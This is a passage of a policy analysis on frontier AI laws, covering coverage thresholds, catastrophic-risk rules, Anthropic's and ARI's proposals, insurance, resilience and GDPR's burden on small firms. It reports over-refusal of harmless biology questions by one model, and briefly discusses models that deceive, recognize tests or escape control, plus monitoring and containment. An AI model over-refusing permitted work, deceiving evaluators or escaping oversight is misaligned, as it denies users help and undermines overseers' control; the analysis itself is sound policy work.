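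### Cost, revenue and research spending

Lawmakers often add a financial test to exempt small companies. The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the cost test made no difference, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million. It would have started to exempt some models later, as chips became cheaper.

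A chip that performs a million billion operations a second needs about 28 million hours to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At $4 an hour, the run costs $111 million. If the price falls to $2, training the same model costs $56 million and the law no longer covers it. The exemption is useful if models of that size have become ordinary and harmless by then, but harmful if they are still dangerous and many more companies can afford them.

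If a law covers only developers that exceed both a cost and a compute threshold, a developer can escape it by staying below either one. For example, Casper and colleagues point out that training text written by people is expensive to produce but uses no compute, while machine-written text is cheap but uses a lot. They want the law to cover any developer that exceeds either threshold.

As first written, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train, as well as any model distilled from one of them at a compute cost above $5 million. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, so a start-up that distilled a single dangerous model for $6 million would have been exempt. The distillation clause mainly covered large companies'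 smaller models, and the 2026 amendment removed it.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. Revenue is easy to audit. The state laws count the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a parent company can't avoid the test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

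A revenue threshold measures past sales, not current research. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing. Under SB 53, it would have only the basic duties and would not need a safety framework. Because the law counts total revenue, it could also cover a supermarket chain that trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP as a large frontier developer, even if the chain earned nothing from AI.

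Research spending is a better test for a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Because the wording includes planned spending, the law can apply before the company finishes a model. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as AI research. Their definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of human-level reasoning across many tasks, and a company's lawyers could dispute at length whether its work had that aim.

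### Measured capability and designation

A law could also set its coverage by what a model can do. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024 on common tests. This would have kept the bill from covering too few models as algorithms improved, and probably as developers used distillation too. Lawmakers later replaced this clause with the $100 million cost test, which kept the bill from covering too many models.

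Deciding which developers to cover by what their models can do has two serious problems. Developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and some of the risks arise during training. A company might find out that the law covered it only after it should already have taken precautions. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. A law could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer above a modest compute threshold to test its models, with stricter duties only for models that show dangerous abilities.

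People also disagree about what the threshold is for. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a model with that ability is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026 unless defenses have improved, even if it is far behind the best models by then. If the worry is about new and unexpected behavior, the most advanced models deserve the most attention. A threshold that rises with the frontier suits the second worry but gradually exempts the models that raise the first. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, partly addressed this by setting a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

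The EU uses a compute threshold but can also designate models individually. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the rules for systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

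In principle, designation is the best protection against a small but dangerous model, but it works only if the regulator knows the model exists and has the staff to examine it. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumed" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a simple cutoff to decide where to look. Designation also makes it harder for a small developer to know whether it will have to comply, and officials could use it to favor one company over another. Fixed criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both problems.

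In the United States, thresholds are harder to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check. A federal agency with the power to set thresholds could act faster. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that US courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress would need to grant this power explicitly. The paper describes a common compromise in which the statute contains a broad definition and an agency maintains a more technical one.

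### How many companies does each threshold cover?

No public register lists the companies above each threshold, and developers rarely publish their training compute, so the figures below are rough estimates. These estimates start from the seven companies on Sexton's list. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (with its affiliates) all have revenue far above $500 million and have probably trained models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Mistral and DeepSeek are less certain to qualify. A few other large companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, may also qualify.

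Sexton cites Epoch AI's count of at least 30 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. If each developer had two or three of them, that would be 10 to 15 companies, and the number has probably grown since.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Financial test | Companies covered (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, basic duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | None | 5–10 |
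| California SB 53, stricter duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million revenue | 5–8 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or distilled from such a model | Over $100 million compute cost for the model ($5 million if distilled), and over $100 million in total | 5–10 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for stricter duties | 5–8 under stricter duties |
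| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for stricter duties | 5–8 under stricter duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | None | 10–20 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | 7–12 |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million training spending in the past year | 5–10 |
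| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | Over $1 billion AI research spending | 5–10 in the US |

The figures for New York's amended act come from the New York State Senate's bill text (2026), and those for Illinois come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Roll Call reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would also define large frontier developers by revenue above $500 million.

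For now, the choice between the American definitions makes little difference, because the same few companies meet nearly all of them. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. These laws therefore do not directly burden thousands of start-ups, although they could still affect them indirectly.

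This could change within a few years. Sexton reports that only a handful of models had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by June 2025, but cites a projection that 239 will have done so by 2030, and that 357 will have passed the EU threshold. These figures are for models, and one developer may release dozens. But if chips become cheap enough for smaller firms to train such models, a fixed compute threshold with no financial test will cover many companies well behind the frontier. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), ARI worries that a threshold based only on a model's characteristics may become obsolete, so it suggests looking at total compute spending of $100 million or more.

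### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would go further and make the company itself the main target. Ball is a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They think a frontier developer resembles a bank more than a drug company, because it keeps changing its models after release and keeps running them on its own computers. The law can approve a medicine as a product because its maker rarely does anything after it leaves the factory that makes it more dangerous. But a bank's services can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so the law supervises the bank itself.

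Their strongest argument is that some of the danger does not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method that the developer had failed to protect. An employee might sabotage the safety tests. Or a developer might own a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two might be dangerous only in combination. A rule that applies to each model above a compute threshold would miss all three cases, but a rule about how the company manages its risks could cover them.

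Company-based rules also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so if the law requires a report for each new one, lawyers have to decide which changes are big enough to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs, and report major decisions in between.

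SB 53 is partly this kind of law. Its stricter duties depend on the company's revenue, and the safety framework it requires must cover internal use and governance. But it requires reports on individual models only for frontier models. A large developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to distill a capable model from a larger one and release it without a report, unless the law treated it as a modified version of the larger model.

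The proposal doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, and they admit they might disagree with each other about how far along that range regulation should go. Someone who wants very light regulation and someone who wants licensing could both support the same definition of a covered developer.

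A company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already handle this in banking and labor law by treating companies under common control as one. The split would also be easy to notice because so few companies are near the frontier.

A harder objection is that a small firm might build a dangerous model. Suppose the cost of training a model with a particular dangerous ability starts at $1 billion and falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it is about $12 million, and a rule for companies that spend $1 billion would not cover most of the developers that could afford to train the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer, but they reply that the largest developers will still create new risks that need their own rules, and that society should prepare for the spread of dangerous models by making critical infrastructure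 harder to attack. Strict limits on who may possess such models are another option, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

Leading developers reach new capabilities first, so rules for them can give governments several years' warning of what cheaper models will be able to do. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and a law that covers only large companies gives no one the power to act against a small one.

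The opposite error is to cover a rich firm whose models pose no catastrophic risk, such as one that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose assistants far behind the frontier. This error is much less serious if the duty is only to test for a few dangerous abilities and publish the results. A company of that size can easily afford the tests, and a clean result is useful information. The error becomes more serious if the law can delay the company's products for months. Anthropic's proposal limits it by covering only developers that have a model above 10²⁵ FLOP as well as high revenue or spending, although this brings back the problem of counting compute.

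### What if an exempt developer reaches the frontier?

The fairness argument for a common standard is that a rule binding only some developers puts them at a disadvantage. Exempting small developers could put the larger ones at such a disadvantage.

Exempting small companies gives most of them no advantage over the developers the rules cover. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on someone else's model, for example, doesn't take business from Google by skipping a biological weapons test. A revenue threshold of $500 million a year also limits how much business an exempt developer can take from its rivals, because it loses the exemption once its revenue passes that amount.

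But SB 53 takes effect slowly for new developers. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new developer that earned $5 billion in 2027 would not need a safety framework until January 2028. By then it might have released several frontier models. Developers also compete for more than current sales. In Gan's model, the main pressure comes from a prize for arriving early, which a laboratory with no revenue can win. If large developers have to wait for test results while that laboratory does not, they have a legitimate complaint, and the laboratory's small size does not make the public any safer.

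The small developer most likely to reach the frontier soon probably has little revenue and a lot of investors' money, since a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP still costs tens of millions of dollars or more. A spending test deals with this case better than the state laws do. ARI's threshold of $100 million would cover a laboratory that spent $600 million a year on training and sold nothing. Anthropic's threshold would not cover it if the laboratory's total research spending stayed below $1 billion, even if its model was as capable as Anthropic's own.

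A spending test would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply, through distillation or a better algorithm. The fairest rule would base the most important duties, such as testing for catastrophic abilities before release, on the model's capability, and only the administrative duties on the company's size. A regulator that could designate models, as the EU's can, could apply the capability-based duties to a company of any size. The three American state laws give no official that power.

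## How can rules target specific catastrophic risks?

A law has to say which dangers the developers it covers must look for. Anthropic and ARI, whose 2026 proposals are among the most detailed, agree on four: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. ARI also includes large-scale manipulation, and chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Rules on weapons and cyberattacks can be fairly exact, because developers can test whether a model has the relevant skills. Tests for loss of control and automated AI research are much weaker, so rules on those risks have to rely more on monitoring and reporting.

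### How good are the tests?

| Risk | Typical test | What a rule can require |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Expert-level questions, and trials that compare people with and without the model | Filters on dangerous requests, and access for vetted researchers |
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Early access for defenders, misuse monitoring, and protection of the model's weights |
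| Loss of control | Staged situations in which the model could deceive or disobey, and monitoring of its use inside the company | Containment, incident reports, and a written argument that the risk is low |
| Automated AI research | Research tasks, and measures of how much faster the developer's own work has become | Regular reports to government, and human review of the AI's work |

Cyber tests are probably the most reliable of these, because a computer can check whether an attack works. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, which take advantage of software flaws, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can fix such flaws and attackers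 can use them, and a test score can't show who will benefit, so a sensible rule would also consider who gets the model first.

To assess the risk of loss of control, a developer needs to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to cause harm, and a test can only imitate such a chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of eight claims to argue that the risk is low, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from misbehavior. It also says the argument could fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes or if their behavior changes suddenly as they get larger. No test score would settle the question, but a law can require a developer to write such an argument and let outsiders challenge it.

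Automated AI research is on the list mainly because it could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Assessing it requires information about the company as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. An outsider can test the first claim on the model but needs the company's records to check the second.

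Task scores may also mislead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat these tests regularly, which is wise given how fast the models improve.

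ARI would address the problem by requiring developers to send the government confidential quarterly reports. These would include, for example, how much computing power a developer's AI systems use for autonomous research and how much of the output a person checks. Developers would also have to report any major change within four business days.

### A complete rule for biological weapons

Researchers have studied biological weapons in unusual detail, which makes them a good example of how a whole rule might work. A hypothetical law could have six parts:

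1. Threat: a model gives someone with basic technical training substantial help in making a known biological weapon.
2. Capability test: the developer switches off the model's safeguards and compares novices who use it with novices who have only the internet.
3. Trigger: safeguards become compulsory unless the trial rules out a doubling of the novices' success rate.
4. Required safeguard: the model refuses the most dangerous requests from everyone, and answers risky but legitimate ones only for verified researchers.
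5. Outside check: an independent laboratory gets the model three weeks before release and tries to get around the safeguards. It tests the model again every month after release.
6. Consequence: the developer can't release the model until it passes. If the model fails later, the developer has to fix it or restrict access.

Anthropic already uses a similar definition of the threat, which it calls CB-1. Its higher level, CB-2, describes a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic puts Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty. There is some evidence of attempted misuse. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is the company's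 own account, and work that "could support" weapons development may still be far from producing a weapon.

The result of the capability test depends heavily on the kind of test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

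In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The participants got no protocols and had to choose their own materials. The core tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble the steps for making a dangerous one. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

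So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI users did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The hypothetical law would make safeguards compulsory because the trial did not rule out a doubling, but a law that required proof of a doubling would leave the same model unrestricted. While tests produce ranges this wide, the burden of proof probably matters more than the exact number in the law.

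The results also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) went back to the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, while 2026 models did better. A regulator that relied on the original trial might have underestimated the newer models. Developers also keep inventing tests, so a law that named today's tests would soon be obsolete. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments.

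Without a law, developers set their own thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons shortly before its August risk report. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, strongly recommends that the company develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and have independent groups assess the risk. The change may have been justified, but a company that sets the threshold, runs the test and sells the model has a conflict of interest.

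A benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio could help define the safeguard. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes its 542 questions, which fall into three tiers: topics that models should keep restricted, topics for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. OpenAI already lists trust-based access among the safeguards for its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6.

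The benchmark also measures how much filters hinder legitimate users. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless questions until early November, when the figure rose to 57 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends users to a weaker model. If a law scored only refusals, a developer could pass by refusing to discuss biology at all, so the law should also set a minimum share of harmless questions that a model must answer.

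A recent case suggests that the outside check is practical, since outside testers found a weakness and OpenAI fixed it within about three weeks. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a backup layer.

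The monthly retests are necessary because a model's refusals can change after release. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same questions on different days.

### Disclosure, process or performance?

The hypothetical law is a performance rule, but lawmakers could choose a weaker version that only requires disclosure or a process.

| | Disclosure rule | Process rule | Performance rule |
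|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish the tests, results and safeguards | Run the novice trial and admit an outside laboratory | Keep the help a novice can get below a fixed limit |
| What it catches | False statements, and weak tests that outsiders can criticize | Developers that avoid looking for the danger | Dangerous models, if the measure is right |
| Main costs | Staff time | Staff time and weeks or months of testing | Testing, delayed releases and blocked legitimate questions |
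| How fast it dates | Slowly | Within about a year, if it names particular tests | The goal lasts, but the measure dates as fast as the tests |

The disclosure version places little burden on developers, and without it critics such as MCNAIR would have little to examine. The process version would have involved SecureBio, but only the performance version would have required OpenAI to act on SecureBio's findings. That version also does the most harm if the test is wrong.

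In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) gives two examples of how hard it is to decide how detailed a rule should be. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a question bank correctly. That is easy to enforce, but a developer can train its model to answer those questions. Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of their tests for biological weapons risk, but did not specify the tests.

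As a reasonable compromise, the statute could state the goal, such as no substantial help for novices, and a regulator could choose the tests and replace them as models improve. The regulator's competence and independence would then matter a great deal, and the two detailed proposals address them quite differently.

### Anthropic's design and ARI's

Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), each covered developer would test its models for the four risks, publish a safety framework and issue a risk report at least every six months. Each developer would also have to start using at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

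Under Anthropic's main option for enforcement, a government agency could act on four grounds: missing documents or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, ban it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go through a court, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

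ARI gives government a much larger role. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and revise them on a fixed schedule. It would draw on industry practice and independent research, but could require more than any company already does. Revisions could change the technical requirements but could never reduce the public's safety margin.

Federal examiners would assess separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually help check compliance, but ARI would never let them decide whether a framework is good enough. In an emergency, a senior official could halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

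| | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer, with required contents | The government sets minimums, and the developer writes a framework that meets them |
| Who checks | An independent evaluator, perhaps the government later | Government examiners, perhaps with accredited firms later |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, on listed grounds and perhaps only through a court | A senior official for 72 hours, and a court after that |
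| When it expires | No date given | After nine years unless Congress renews it |

Suppose an outside laboratory finds, a week before release, that a model's safeguards fail and that the model would help a novice make a pathogen. The developer disagrees and wants to release it anyway. Current state laws would allow this unless the developer's own framework forbade it. Anthropic's remedies, as written, mostly take effect after a release. Under them, the developer would risk a fine, a ban on its next model and, in an extreme case, a restriction on this one. ARI would require the framework to specify when the developer must stop, with a halt during any dispute about safeguards. The emergency order would be a backup.

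ARI's design is stronger in this case, but the government would need many skilled examiners from the first day, and the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers. The rule against lowering standards could also backfire. If a required filter turned out to block useful medical work without preventing harm, the regulator could remove it only by showing that safety would not suffer, and there is often no reliable test for that.

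Anthropic's design could start sooner, but it depends on evaluators that the company admits barely exist yet. If the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, a lenient evaluator could leave it powerless. Anthropic recognizes that companies may seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. Requiring such assignments would bring its proposal closer to ARI's.

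### Private regulators and compulsory insurance

Hadfield would create a market of private regulators, an idea she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Government would set a required outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do. It would license several competing regulators to design the tests, and every developer would have to satisfy one of these regulators. A regulator whose methods failed to achieve the outcome would lose its license and therefore all its customers.

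This would attract private money and talent to the science of testing, which badly needs both. Hadfield thinks such regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones. However, they would compete for business from the companies they regulate, and it could take years to discover that one was too lenient about catastrophic risks. A government can judge a regulator of driverless cars by counting crashes, but if no AI-assisted pandemic occurs, it can't tell whether the tests worked or nobody tried to cause one. There may also be too few frontier developers to support several regulators.

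Hadfield's proposal for a national register of frontier models may be more useful in the short term. Developers would give the government confidential information about each model, and businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered one. The government could quickly stop commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

Compulsory insurance would put a price on risk. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, expects little from a broad requirement for many companies to carry about $100 million of cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout thinks a better law would require only the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from an insurer that no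 single developer owned.

An insurer with that much to lose would have good reason to inspect its customers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its prices to what it finds. But Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse AI policies much above $500 million. He suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer they own jointly, and that government threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers don't. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of a policy's limit for smaller policies. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

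The insurance scheme could support a safety standard, but serious problems make it a poor substitute for one. Insurers have handled known dangers fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the COVID-19 lockdowns surprised them, and AI may too. And if courts judge developers by the normal practice of their industry, a single insurer for all of them could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Even under strict liability, $2 billion would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a pandemic.

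### What a short list of risks leaves out

A law that names four or five dangers can miss a new one. Anthropic's list leaves out large-scale manipulation, which ARI includes, so even people who favor targeting disagree about what to list. Both proposals allow the list to grow. Anthropic expects the covered risks to change as understanding improves, and ARI's regulator could add a risk but never remove one. ARI's examiners would also have to report any imminent danger that the rules did not cover, which could justify an emergency order. Some emergency power seems necessary because a list can only include dangers somebody has thought of. The time limit and the court are equally important, because without them the list would no longer limit the government.

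Weak tests can also create false confidence. An official who read in early 2026 that AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory could have relaxed just as the models' advice was improving. But even without a law, developers use the same imperfect tests to decide whether to release a model. A rule can reduce the problem by requiring developers to state their uncertainty, repeat the tests, and keep safeguards on when the result is unclear. It is harder to stop politicians and the public from treating a passed test as proof of safety.

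A narrow law also does nothing about more common harms. Anthropic's September system card covers catastrophic risks, but also child safety, mental health, elections and surveillance. The law Anthropic proposes would not require tests for those other harms. This gap matters little if other laws deal with them, and a regulator that only has to cover the law's four subjects can learn them properly. The objection becomes much stronger if a narrow federal law stops states from acting on the harms it leaves out.

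### Strengthening society's defenses

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever the leading developers do. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks, and want to make it central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that much AI governance focused on changing models and how developers release them, and had recommended ways for society to adapt.

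Two of the three, Kapoor and Narayanan, make the detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that limits on release depend on a single barrier, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To maintain the barrier, governments would need ever stricter controls on what people may publish. They also point out that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding some software flaws. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders used them to make software safer.

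For biology, they would intervene at later steps that an attacker must still complete. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures work whichever AI model the attacker uses, or if the attacker uses none. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also recommends defenses against specialized AI tools for biological design, which a law on frontier developers might not cover.

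Anthropic agrees about most of this. Half of its framework concerns resilience, including DNA screening, systems to detect new pathogens, stockpiles of respirators and faster repair of software flaws. The main disagreement is about stopping releases. Kapoor and Narayanan object most to restrictions that rest on predicted harm, fall on companies instead of attackers, and bypass normal lawmaking. The restrictions that Anthropic and ARI propose rest on predicted harm and fall on companies, but they would not bypass normal lawmaking, since both proposals would need a statute and involve the courts.

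If release limits buy only a few months, that is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but a few months can still matter. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Anthropic notes that the most important defenses take years to build. Governments have also been slow to build them, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame partly on the number of agencies and organizations that would have to work together.

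Resilience measures are also much better developed for some risks than for others. A city can stockpile respirators and a hospital can patch its software, but there are no comparable measures for loss of control or automated AI research. Anthropic suggests ways to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, but says this work is at an early stage. Rules for developers are still the main defense against those two risks.

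## Do safety rules burden small firms more?

A rule that covers firms of every size usually costs small firms a larger share of their income, because part of the cost is the same for every firm. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois largely avoid this by giving small developers few duties or none. But they put more strain on a developer just above the revenue threshold than on Google, and they could affect exempt firms that depend on a covered developer's models.

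### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Suppose a law costs every firm $2 million a year for lawyers who work out what it requires, staff who write the safety framework, and a system for reporting incidents. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $500 million and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Other costs grow with the business, since a developer with more users has more activity to monitor for misuse. If these come to another 0.5 percent of revenue, the totals look like this:

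| Annual revenue | Fixed cost | Cost that grows | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | $50,000 | $2.05 million | 20.5% |
| $500 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | 0.9% |
| $20 billion | $2 million | $100 million | $102 million | 0.51% |

The largest firm pays about 50 times as much as the smallest, but its share of revenue is only about a fortieth as large.

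The cost of testing depends more on the model's abilities than on its sales. A laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A law that required such trials would therefore mostly raise fixed costs. If the fixed cost rose to $20 million, it would take 4 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million and 0.1 percent from one that earns $20 billion. A two-month audit delay would also be harder on a developer with no other product to sell than on Google, which would still have its advertising business.

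For a developer that has raised a lot of money and sold very little, investment is a better comparison for compliance costs than revenue. A laboratory with $10 million in sales and $1 billion from investors can easily afford $2 million, which is 0.2 percent of the money it raised. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares compliance costs with the total investment in each model.

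### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. It applies to any firm that processes the data of people in the EU, so it is a useful example of a costly rule that covers both small and large firms.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018 and recorded which outside vendors each site used, for example to show advertisements or count visitors. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep large vendors, so market concentration (how much of the market the largest companies hold) rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

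By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 percent higher. The harm to small vendors may therefore have been mostly temporary. However, vendor use had been growing for years, so it might have risen further without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying.

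Mobile apps seem to have suffered more. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the drop in new apps probably matters more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell by almost the same percentage as the total, which suggests that the law also discouraged apps people would have used.

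A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes how many apps left because of the law. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day almost two months before the law took effect. There was no similar drop in Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps. This is a strong objection to blaming the law for the loss of a third of all apps, but a weaker one to the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too.

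Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the law discouraged some apps, though the exact number is unknown.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared the change in the number of EU investment deals in young technology companies with the change in US deals over the same period, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly EU deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to the US, and by 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. The fall was only slightly larger for these younger companies, so most of the effect was a general loss of interest in European technology companies.

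Foreign investors pulled back more than domestic ones, perhaps because they found it harder to judge the legal risk. Jia and colleagues measured a 22 percent fall in deals with foreign investors and a 12 percent fall in deals with domestic ones. In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues found that US investors partly made up for their withdrawal by joining deals that European investors led.

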